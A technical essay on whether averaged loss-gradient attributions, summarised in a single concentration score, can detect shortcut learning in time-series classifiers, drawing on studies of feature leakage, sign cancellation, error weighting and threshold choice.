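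Shah and colleagues cite earlier sanity checks that also favour plain gradients. Experimenters scrambled a network's weights or its training labels, which should change a valid explanation. Plain gradients changed, while integrated gradients and several other methods with better-looking maps failed the checks.

### Keeping the top pixels and retraining

Invented networks can't show how often sensitivity and reliance part ways in practice. Shah and colleagues investigated this for image classifiers with a test they call DiffROAR:

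1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

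The difference is positive if large gradients mark the more useful pixels, and it averages zero for a random ranking. Retraining is needed because masked images look very different from ordinary ones, and the original network might do badly on them for that reason alone.

The results were mixed for simple fully connected networks. The difference was positive for every k below 100% on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing the gradient ranking was no better than a random one. The results were much worse for ResNets. With a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10 (two collections of everyday images), the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new network than those with the largest.

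These experiments used the gradient of the predicted class's score. Shah and colleagues repeated them with the gradient of the loss, which the SAG score also uses, and the ResNets' values were still negative for k below 30%. Not all image networks have this problem. With 20% of the pixels kept, the difference was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet121, but it was positive for InceptionV3 and VGG11, at only 2 and 1 points.

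Networks did far better after adversarial training, which alters each input slightly to raise the loss and trains the network on the altered version. With 20% of the pixels kept, the same three architectures then reached roughly 15 points. Adversarial training discourages a network from reacting strongly to small changes in irrelevant pixels, which may be why its gradients are more informative. Ibarra and colleagues used ordinary training.

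This is the best evidence against premise 1, and it includes the architecture on which the SAG score was tried. But DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume both networks learn the same features. They also point out that their test is uninformative when all values are positive in one class and negative in the other, because every selection of pixels is then equally good.

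The two tests also compare different things. DiffROAR ranks thousands of pixels within single images and keeps at least 5% of them, while the SAG score concerns one time step whose gradient, averaged over a class, is far larger than the rest. When one pixel stands out that much, a ranking can be poor overall and still put the right pixel first.

### Feature leakage

To find out why the gradients did so badly, Shah and colleagues built a data set in which they knew where the information was. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other, in random order. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block is a square with a few lines in it, and it looks the same in both classes.

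A ResNet18 and a fully connected network both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of their decisions, so they didn't rely on it. Their gradients still highlighted both blocks, so someone looking at the gradient map would wrongly conclude that the null block mattered.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the networks were sensitive to the null block because *other* images had their digit there. They call this feature leakage. A network that has to find a digit in either of two places must be able to react to both, including the one that is empty in a given image. The gradient correctly reflects this sensitivity, because strokes drawn into the null block could change the output, but it doesn't show what determined the output for that image.

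Shah and colleagues tested this explanation with a second data set, BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always on top. There, the gradients of the same ordinary networks highlighted the digit and not the null block. The result held for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten. The researchers also considered whether the misleading gradients might be left over from the random initial weights. That seems unlikely, since the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

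BlockMNIST-Top matters more for the SAG score than the negative DiffROAR values do, because its digit, like the planted spike, has a fixed place. A separate test showed that these networks relied on the top block. When the experimenters moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to guessing. So in the case closest to a planted spike, ordinary gradients pointed to the part of the input that the network used. The analogy isn't perfect, since a digit fills half of an image and a spike is a single value.

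Leakage might even help the test. A natural feature such as the dip in GunPoint comes a little earlier in some recordings and later in others, so leakage would spread its gradient over all those steps. A cue that always appears at the same time step would then stand out more clearly, though a shortcut that changes position would be harder to find.

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers, where d is even. Its label y is 1 or −1, and the signal is y times a fixed vector u* of length 1. The signal appears in one block, chosen at random from the first d/2. Every block contains weak noise of size η, and the last d/2 blocks contain only noise.

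Theorem 1 is about a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, meaning one that maximizes its smallest margin of correctness over all the data. According to the theorem, if η is less than 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every input, has the same length c > 0 in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the others. If d is 10 and the signal is in block 3, the gradient is as large in blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5, which contain only noise, as in block 3.

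The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, not that training always finds it. But in an experiment with ten blocks of one number each and no noise, a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted. It classified every test input correctly and had equal gradients at all five places where the signal could be.

The same theorem covers a signal in a fixed position. If d is 2, only the first block can contain the signal, and the whole gradient is on that block. The theorem also applies directly to the loss gradient, the quantity that the SAG score averages.

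Switching to a different attribution method doesn't prevent leakage. On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues found it with integrated gradients and four other methods, including occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Covering parts of the null block had an effect even though blanking all of it changed almost no decisions, presumably because the scores moved without crossing the decision threshold. When the digit was always on top, all five methods highlighted only the digit.

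### Adding the same function to every score

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises an objection that seems to rule out any use of gradients. A network turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score. Since g can be any differentiable function, two networks that always make the same predictions can have completely different score gradients.

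Suppose the three-step classifier with the margin m = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ has a class 1 score of m and a class 0 score of 0, and we then add 100x₃ to both scores.

| Gradient of | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Share of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the class 1 score, before | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| the class 1 score, after | 2 | −1 | 100.5 | 97% |
| the margin, before and after | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 14% |

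Anyone who looked only at the class 1 score would now think that step 3 decided everything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such a change to VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities were the same as before the change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that even without deliberate tampering, two ordinary training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients.

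The SAG score escapes this objection because it uses the loss. Write fₖ for the score of class k, pₖ for its probability, and yₖ for a label that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The loss gradient at step t is then

∂L/∂xₜ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∂fₖ/∂xₜ.

Adding g to every score adds Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∂g/∂xₜ to the loss gradient. The probabilities and the labels each sum to 1, so the factors pₖ − yₖ sum to zero and the extra term vanishes. With two classes, g cancels when one subtracts one score from the other to get the margin. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the loss gradient doesn't change. Their objection also can't explain the negative DiffROAR values, because those appeared with loss gradients too.

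Their second construction does affect the loss gradient. It adds a very small, very fast ripple, ε·sin(ωx), which changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient at a step by as much as εω. A ripple of height 0.001 with ω = 10,000 would add up to 10 to the gradient, as much as the low-variance network had at step 1. One could add the same ripple to the margin at a single time step, and only series with a margin within 0.001 of zero could change class. So no gradient at a point, whether of the loss or anything else, can guarantee that larger changes to the input matter. But ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce such a ripple at one particular time step.

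Their experiments suggest that a milder form of the problem occurs in practice. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), along with variants whose training penalised certain irregularities in the gradients. Then they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of either of two variants than when they were chosen using its own. These were gradients of the score, so the result doesn't transfer directly to gradients of the loss. Still, it suggests that a good deal of an ordinary network's gradient is unrelated to its decisions.

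### Benchmarks on time series

All the trained networks in these experiments classified images. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the first large comparison of attribution methods on time series in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated artificial series with 50 time steps and 50 values at each step. They marked the class by raising the values in a known region for one class and lowering them for the other. Then they trained several kinds of network and compared the maps from about ten attribution methods with the known regions.

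In this benchmark, the maps were often hardly better than random ones, although the networks classified more than 95% of the series correctly. The methods tended to find the right time steps but highlight nearly all 50 channels there, including those without any signal. When Ismail and colleagues rearranged the same data into series with a single channel, the maps from a convolutional network became accurate. The SAG experiments used only single-channel series, so the benchmark's main failure doesn't apply to them. However, the evidence that single-channel maps are accurate is weaker than the evidence for the failure, because it consists of a few example maps.

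One of their comparisons also fits the leakage explanation. For plain gradients in a convolutional network, a combined measure of precision and recall was 0.331 when the informative region was always in the middle and 0.225 when its position varied between series. The difference could have other causes.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, used a setting much closer to that of the SAG score. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on single-channel series of 150 steps, the same length as those in GunPoint. Each series was random noise plus one feature, which was a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a slope. The classes differed in the height or the length of the feature. The measure of success runs from 0 for a random map to 1 for a map that ranks every step of the feature above all the steps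 outside it.

Averaged over the eight data sets and both classes, plain gradients scored about 0.23 for the ResNet and 0.37 for InceptionTime, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Integrated gradients, the standard remedy for saturation, brought no general improvement. They scored below 0.2 for the ResNet and about the same as plain gradients for InceptionTime. Plain gradients did best on pulses in InceptionTime, scoring between 0.27 and 0.75, but they scored only 0.18 to 0.33 on pulses in the ResNet.

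These numbers probably understate how well gradients would locate a spike in a fixed place. Leakage occurs when networks can classify by position, which Baer and colleagues prevented by placing each feature at random. To score well on their measure, a map must also cover the whole feature, which is 30 or 60 steps long. A network may recognise a raised level just by its edges, and a map that correctly marked only the edges would score badly.

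They also checked the maps by perturbation, replacing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked time steps first with zeros or noise and comparing how much confidence fell. This check often disagreed with the comparison against the known locations. The maps for class 1 did better against the known locations in seven of the eight data sets, while the maps for class 0 did better under perturbation in six. Across individual series, the correlation between the two results ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Even in very simple data, whether a map marks the informative steps is evidently a separate question from whether it marks the steps the output depends on, and the second question is the one that matters for a suspected shortcut.

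Newer work is not much more encouraging. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reports that no method it tested on time series closely matched the known distribution of important steps. The best were RISE and LIME, which alter many parts of the input and observe the output instead of using gradients. *TimeSliver* (2026) extends retraining to time series. It keeps only the highest-ranked time steps in both the training and test data, retrains four different architectures and averages their accuracy. This procedure can rank attribution methods against each other, but it doesn't directly test premise 1 because, unlike DiffROAR, it doesn't compare the highest-ranked steps with the lowest-ranked ones.

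*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) discusses a weakness of benchmarks with known feature locations. The experimenter knows where the feature is but not whether the network uses it. If the feature is the only difference between the classes and the network is accurate, the network probably uses it. But generating the data may accidentally introduce another difference, which the network may learn as a shortcut. A map that correctly showed the shortcut would then count as wrong.

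His software package generates series with features in known places and includes a measure called the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest value of a map lies inside the feature. This check is well suited to the SAG score because an alarm depends on a single peak. Running the pointing game on class-averaged loss gradients, with narrow pulses at a fixed step, would test premise 1 on the kind of data for which Ibarra and colleagues designed their score. The series would also need some steps that hardly vary to cover the low-variance case.

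## What averaging over a class keeps and what it cancels

The SAG score uses the average of the gradients over a class, and premise 2 requires that average to represent the individual series. Even if the gradients marked the right values in every series, how well the average represents them would still depend on how much each series counts, whether the gradients agree in sign, and whether the shortcut is in the same place in every series.

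### How much each series counts

In a two-class network, the loss gradient of a series is its margin gradient times p − y, the probability of class 1 minus the correct label. This factor is the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m. Since dp/dm = p(1 − p), it comes to −p(1 − p)/p = p − 1 for a class 1 series, whose loss is −log p, and to p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p for a class 0 series, whose loss is −log(1 − p). The gradient profile of class 1 is therefore

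δ(t,1) = |(1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) · ∂mᵢ/∂xₜ|,

and the profile of class 0 has pᵢ in place of 1 − pᵢ. So the class mean is a weighted mean of margin gradients, and the weight of each series is the network's error on it.

The weights can be very unequal. Suppose a class has 25 training series, about as many as each class of GunPoint. The network classifies 24 of them correctly with a margin of 5, so each has an error of 0.0067. It gets the other one wrong by a margin of 1, for an error of 0.73. That one series has 82% of the total weight, so the average is about as stable as a plain average over one or two series.

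The weights can differ widely even among series the network classifies correctly. When the network is confident and right, its error on a class 1 series is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin, so each extra point of margin divides the weight by about 2.7. A series with a margin of 8 counts about 55 times as much as one with a margin of 12, although the network has learned both almost perfectly.

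This matters for shortcuts because a strong cue tends to produce a large margin. Series that contain the cue then contribute little to the profile, which comes mostly from series where the cue is weak or missing. The network may still be sensitive to the cue's time step in those series, through feature leakage, so the shortcut can still appear in the profile, but this isn't guaranteed.

The weighting is better suited to estimating how important each example is for training. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) uses the size of p − y for this, since examples with large errors change the network most. A test for shortcuts should show what the network relies on now, so the confident series are at least as relevant as the difficult ones.

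The factor is harmless in a map of a single series, where it scales every time step equally. It causes problems only when gradients are added up across examples that the network fits unequally well. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a search for the training documents that taught a language model a given fact. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − p. In one setting, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. It found all of them when the researchers also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document instead of averaging over the whole text. The factor is the same for time series, but these gradients were taken with respect to the network's weights, so the size of the improvement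 is only weak evidence about time series.

*GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying data with missing parts, avoids the factor by differentiating the predicted class's score, but a single class score is open to Srinivas and Fleuret's objection about added functions. With two classes, differentiating the margin, which equals the log-odds of class 1, avoids both problems. Ibarra and colleagues could have averaged margin gradients without extra computation.

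### Which class raises the alarm

In a linear classifier, the margin gradient is the list of weights w for every series. Averaging over a class only multiplies this list by the mean error in the class, and the division in the SAG score removes that number again. Both classes therefore get the same score:

SAG(0) = SAG(1) = max|wₜ| / Σ|wₜ|.

A linear network has the same margin gradient for every series, so even if it relied entirely on a spike planted in class 1, it would trigger the alarm for both classes or for neither. The class scores can differ only if nonlinearity makes the margin gradient change from one series to another.

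Nonlinearity need not favour the class that contains the cue, as three small invented networks show. As in the saturation example, class 1 has a spike of height 2 at the first of 100 steps, where class 0 has the value 0. In the networks, s stands for 0.1(x₂ + … + x₁₀₀), and max(0, z), a standard component of networks such as ResNet18, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Margin | SAG score of class 0 | SAG score of class 1 |
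|---|---|---|
| 10 · max(0, x₁ − 1) − 5 + s | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 − 10 · max(0, 1 − x₁) + s | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5x₁ − 5 + s | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three networks give the same margin for every series in the data, −5 + s in class 0 and 5 + s in class 1, and they rely on the spike equally. Yet the test flags class 1 in one network, class 0 in another and both classes in the linear one. The result depends only on where between 0 and 2 the margin rises.

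So an alarm for class 1 shows that the margin is steep at one time step near the class 1 series, especially near those with large errors, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is in class 1. Ibarra and colleagues do use the score to infer which class has the shortcut, and in their experiment this usually worked, since the spiked class had the higher score in 21 of 24 data sets. ResNet18 networks trained on spikes evidently tend to resemble the network in the top row. It is unclear why, and a natural cue, such as a value that is unusually low in one class, might not behave the same way.

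The test never flagged class 0 alone in these data sets, so a user would have lost nothing by ignoring which class it flagged. The useful information in an alarm is the time step, and the user should compare the values at that step in both classes.

### Gradients of opposite sign

Suppose a class has two series of four steps, with equal weights and the gradients (4, 1, 1, 1) and (−4, 1, 1, 1). The signed average is (0, 1, 1, 1). In both series, the first step's gradient is by far the largest in absolute value, but it averages to zero. The other three steps each hold 1/3 of the total, so the score is 1/3. Averaging the absolute values gives (4, 1, 1, 1), and the first step holds 4/7 of the total.

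The factor p − y can't cause such a cancellation because it has the same sign for every series in a class. The margin gradient has to change sign, so that raising the value at a step pushes the network towards class 1 in some series and towards class 0 in others. This happens when the network reacts to the size of a value and not to its sign. For example, technicians might sometimes mount a sensor upside down, so that the telltale spike points up in half of the class 1 recordings and down in the rest. A network with the margin 5|x₁| − 5 + s would recognise both kinds. Its margin gradient at step 1 would be 5 for upward spikes and −5 for downward ones, and the SAG score of class 1 would be 0.01, as low as it can be with the remaining 99 steps. A 60–40 split would raise the score only to 0.09.

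Small shifts in time can do the same. A network may detect a sudden rise by subtracting one value from the next, so its gradient is −1 at the first step and 1 at the second. If the rise comes one step later in half of the series, the average gradient at the second step is zero, because the 1 from one half cancels the −1 from the other.

Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) demonstrate this cancellation on a trained network in *NeuralSens*, a software package for analysing networks through their derivatives. They generated data in which the output was X₁² − 0.5·X₂ plus a little noise, and added a third input, X₃, that had no effect. After training, the mean derivative was close to zero for both X₁ and X₃, although X₁ mattered most. The standard deviation was about 2 for X₁ and 0.03 for X₃. They also give the practical example of electricity demand in Madrid, which rises in cold weather because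 of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning. The derivative with respect to temperature is negative in winter and positive in summer, so an average over the whole year would understate the effect of temperature.

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, have long known about this cancellation. The classic Morris method averages the effects of changing one input at many points. According to *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014), Campolongo and colleagues later introduced a version that averages absolute values to avoid the cancellation. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) warns that cancellation can lead people to misjudge an input's importance, and describes a measure that averages the squared derivatives.

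Signed averaging also cancels noise, which is a reason not to simply use absolute values in the SAG score. Suppose the gradient at a spike is 1 in all 25 series of a class, while the gradients at the other 149 steps vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The signed average gives a score of about 0.30, well above the threshold. With absolute values, the noise at the 149 steps adds up instead of cancelling, and the score is only about 0.08.

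The error weights undo much of this benefit. In the example with 24 confident series, one series supplies 82% of the weight, so averaging cancels little of the noise and the signed score falls to about 0.09. This could help explain why all the misses came from small training sets, though nobody has tested that.

### Shortcuts that change position

A cue that moves around produces several smaller peaks. Suppose it is equally likely to appear at any of K positions and the profile has the same height a at each. The sum of the profile is then at least K · a, so

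SAG ≤ a/(K · a) = 1/K.

The score can reach 0.167 with six positions, but it can't exceed 0.143 with seven. Seven positions are therefore enough to keep the score below a threshold of 0.15, even if the network relies entirely on the cue.

The robot dog's accelerometer took 65 measurements per second, so seven consecutive steps cover about a tenth of a second. An assistant who pushes the robot at the edge of the carpet is unlikely to time the push that precisely, unless the recording starts with the push.

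The bound assumes that the gradient is zero everywhere else. In practice, fewer positions are often enough. Most of the planted spikes scored around 0.2, and the effect of two equally likely positions can be estimated by assuming the rest of the profile stays the same. If each series had a gradient only at its own spike, averaging would halve the peak, and only 2 of the 19 detected spikes (those in ECGFiveDays and FreezerRegularTrain) would remain above the threshold. If feature leakage gave every series the full gradient at both positions, 17 would remain. A convolutional network would probably fall somewhere in between, which would be easy to test with moving spikes.

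### Shortcuts in part of a class

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example of a shortcut found in only some members of a class. It examined an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses very well in a widely used photo collection. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed, and the classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less certain that the picture showed a horse, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

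A class average dilutes such a cue. Suppose a fifth of the series in a class contain a spike, the spike holds half of the gradient in each of them, and the other series have the same total gradient, spread evenly. With equal weights, the score is about 0.1. If the cue also raises the margin by 2 in otherwise confident series, the error weights reduce the score to about 0.02. Averaging absolute or squared gradients doesn't solve this. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the mean squared derivative assigns low importance to an input that matters greatly in only a few samples, and recommends looking at the distribution of the derivatives.

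Lapuschkin and colleagues kept the individual maps apart instead. They show why with pictures of ships, where the network may respond to the wheelhouse in one picture and to the sails or the bow in another. The average of all these maps marks only the centre of the image. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels by going backwards through the model.
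2. Shrink all maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Use the algorithm's eigenvalues to judge how many clearly separate groups there are, and have a person look at them.

For horses, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in a neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through the maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, because around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky.

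Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that SpRAy groups maps by position, so a single watermark in varying places would fall into several clusters. The two groups for the source tag are a mild case, though a person would recognise the tag in both. Their Segment Attribution Tables group by content instead. Software divides each image into named segments such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The table records the absolute value of the average attribution in each segment and the segment's rank within the image. The researchers then average across all images for each segment name. Opposite signs can still cancel within a segment, but not between images.

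Hinns and Martens tested the tables on networks that told horses from zebras, after adding watermarks to random corners of some zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one, whereas accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than a real search. They put "watermark" on the list of segments themselves and computed the tables only on test images that had one, and someone who doesn't suspect a watermark would have no reason to do either. Time series also rarely come with named parts, although heartbeats, with their standard sequence of waves, might be an exception.

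*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the problem of partial shortcuts. Its method compares the attribution maps of three networks for each image: the suspect network, a reference network trained on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected cue, such as a person's sex. Regions that the suspect network shares with the cue predictor, after allowing for what the reference network explains, count as evidence of a shortcut. The method then sorts the images into groups with similar patterns, for instance eight groups.

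In one test, a network learned to recognise blond hair from training data with nine times as many blond women as blond men. Of the ten images most typical of one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the network got nine wrong. A single map for the whole data set would not have isolated these images. But covering the regions that the method linked to the shortcut had inconsistent effects, so the maps are weaker evidence than the error rates that the network relied on the shortcut. The method also needs a balanced training set and labels for the suspected cue, so it can't replace a test meant to work when no cue is suspected in advance.

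### Signed means, absolute means and ranks

Another way to combine maps is by rank. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of each image by importance and takes each region's median rank over the data set. For a time series, one would rank the steps by absolute gradient. The error weights then have no effect, since multiplying all gradients of a series by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

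| | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series with a large error | can dominate | can dominate | counts like any other |
| Cue whose gradient changes sign | cancels | remains | remains |
| Random noise at other steps | mostly cancels | adds up | matters little if the cue is stronger |
| Cue in a fifth of the series | diluted | diluted | usually lost |
| Share of the gradient at the top step | kept | kept | lost |

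(Using the margin instead of the loss removes the problem in the top row for both means.)

The bottom row shows why ranks alone can't replace the SAG score. A step can have a median rank of 1 whether it holds 60% of the gradient in every series or only 2%. Ranks can show where a network is most sensitive, but a user would need to compare it with another network to tell whether that sensitivity is unusual.

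The SAG score already requires a gradient for every training series, so one can save these gradients and calculate the other summaries from them. For GunPoint, they form a table of 50 rows, one per series, and 150 columns, one per time step. A time step with a large mean absolute gradient but a small signed mean deserves a closer look, because the network is sensitive there but in different directions for different series. With only 50 series, one can also plot each gradient and check whether a few share a peak that the average has flattened.

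## How concentrated a profile must be before it is unusual

For premise 3 to hold, networks without shortcuts must rarely reach the threshold. Ibarra and colleagues use the same threshold of 0.15 for series of 24 steps and series of 900, but whether 0.15 is unusual depends on the length of the series, the kind of network and how it was trained.

### One threshold at different lengths

In a flat profile of T steps, each step holds 1/T of the total, so the peak must be 0.15 · T times the mean to reach a score of 0.15. That is 3.6 times the mean for a series of 24 steps and 135 times for one of 900.

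Even a network that has learned nothing doesn't have a flat profile, because its averaged gradients vary at random. As a rough baseline, suppose that the signed averages at the T steps are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero. This is plausible because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the gradient of a linear model with random weights is white noise. The absolute values of these draws average 0.80 standard deviations. With 24 steps, the largest absolute value is typically about 2.2 standard deviations, so the score is 2.2/(24 × 0.80), or roughly 0.12. With 900 steps, the largest is about 3.4, and the score is 0.005.

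| Data set | Steps | Flat profile | Noise | Clean model, classes 0 and 1 | Peak needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 0.042 | 0.12 | 0.146 and 0.099 | 3.6 × mean |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface2 | 65 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.057 and 0.051 | 9.8 × mean |
| GunPoint | 150 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.035 and 0.036 | 22.5 × mean |
| FreezerRegularTrain | 301 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.104 and 0.097 | 45 × mean |
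| WormsTwoClass | 900 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.011 and 0.009 | 135 × mean |

The clean ItalyPowerDemand model came closest to a false alarm, and its profile is about as concentrated as noise. With 24 steps, noise alone would exceed 0.15 about 9% of the time in each class, but with 40 steps it almost never would. WormsTwoClass has the opposite problem, because its class 0 profile could become 13 times as concentrated without setting off an alarm.

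### Peak-to-mean ratios

The obvious correction is to multiply each score by T, which gives the ratio of the peak to the mean of the profile. Applied to the published scores, it produces an awkward list:

| Model and class | Steps | SAG score | Peak-to-mean ratio | Alarm at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand, spiked, class 1 | 24 | 0.2511 | 6 | yes |
| Coffee, spiked, class 1 | 286 | 0.1123 | 32 | no |
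| GunPoint, spiked, class 1 | 150 | 0.2176 | 33 | yes |
| FreezerRegularTrain, clean, class 0 | 301 | 0.1036 | 31 | no |
| BeetleFly, clean, class 1 | 512 | 0.0663 | 34 | no |

The clean BeetleFly and FreezerRegularTrain models have about the same ratio as the spiked GunPoint model, and five times the ratio of the spiked ItalyPowerDemand model. A threshold just above 34, the highest clean ratio, would avoid all false alarms but find only 11 of the 24 planted spikes, compared with 19 for the uncorrected score. The ratio still finds fewer spikes if these two datasets are left out as oddities. The highest clean ratio is then 19, for DodgerLoopWeekend, and a threshold just above it finds 13 of the remaining 22 spikes, compared with 17 for the uncorrected score.

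So the correction makes the test worse, probably because it assumes that a healthy network spreads its gradient over the whole series, as noise would. If a network reacts to a feature w steps wide and ignores the rest, its score is about 1/w however long the series is. The clean BeetleFly score of 0.0663 matches a gradient spread evenly over about 15 steps, whether the series has 50 steps or 512. A planted spike is one step wide at any length, and it held around a fifth of the gradient in both short and long series. A score above the threshold of 0.15 means the gradient is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over fewer than seven steps, which is a sensible criterion for most lengths.

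The threshold of 0.15 fails for very short series, where noise alone can push a score above it. One fix is to keep the threshold and also require a score of at least twice the noise level for that length. On the published scores, this would affect only ItalyPowerDemand, where the threshold would rise to about 0.24. The spiked class (0.2511) would still exceed it, and the untouched class (0.1527) would no longer be flagged. But this rule comes from looking at the same 24 data sets, so it would need a test on others.

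### Entropy and the Gini index

The SAG score uses only the largest value of the profile and the sum. Two common alternatives use every value. Write qₜ for the share of the total at step t. The entropy is H = −Σ qₜ log qₜ, which reaches its maximum, log T, when the profile is flat, so log T − H measures concentration. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, sorts the shares from smallest to largest and computes

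G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ q₍ₖ₎ · (T − k + ½)/T.

It is 0 for a flat profile and close to 1 when one step out of many accounts for the entire total. The next table shows all three measures for a small profile and two variations on it, using natural logarithms.

| Profile | Peak share | log T − H | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

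The peak share is the same for the first two profiles, although the second has all its gradient on three steps. Repeating the profile also halves the peak share but doesn't change the other two measures.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, treat that last property as one of six requirements for a sparsity measure. Of the fifteen measures they checked, only the Gini index met all six. The peak share was not among the fifteen, but it would fail three of the requirements because it halves when the profile is repeated, ignores transfers between two steps below the peak, and doesn't rise when steps with zero gradient are added.

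These requirements describe a good measure of overall inequality, but a search for a single suspicious step needs something slightly different. In profiles of 150 steps, as in GunPoint, pure noise has a Gini index of about 0.41, because its small values are much smaller than its large ones. A profile that is flat except for one step with 21.8% of the total, the peak share in the spiked GunPoint model, has a Gini index of only 0.21. The index therefore rates noise as more concentrated than the spike. The entropy measure correctly rates the spike as more concentrated, with 0.57 against 0.28 for noise. The peak share separates them most clearly, with 0.218 for the spike and 0.024 for noise, and is the best of the three for a cue at one fixed step. Entropy would be a useful second check for a cue that covers several steps.

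### Padding, strides and recurrent layers

A network's design can concentrate its gradient before the data have any effect. Padding is the obvious candidate for such an effect in the SAG experiment, because the planted spike was right next to the padded zeros.

Padding by itself should lower the gradient at the ends of an input rather than raise it. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted the routes by which each pixel can influence an image network's output, and found fewer for pixels at the border. The same happens in one dimension. With a window three steps wide and one zero of padding at each end, the first step falls into two windows and a step in the middle falls into three, and the gap grows with each layer.

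The subtler effects could raise it. ResNet-18 has five layers that halve the length of their input, and these layers often use the padding on only one side, which is the top and left in images and would be the start in a series. Alsallakh and colleagues found that this makes the learned filters lopsided. Enlarging the images from 224 to 225 pixels per side, so that the padding is used equally on both sides, reduced the asymmetry and raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.93% to 70.27%.

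Padding is even at all five layers only if the input length is one more than a multiple of 32. If the time series version of ResNet18 has the same layout, only one of the 24 data sets meets this condition, the robot dog data with 65 steps. Alsallakh and colleagues left one-dimensional networks to future work.

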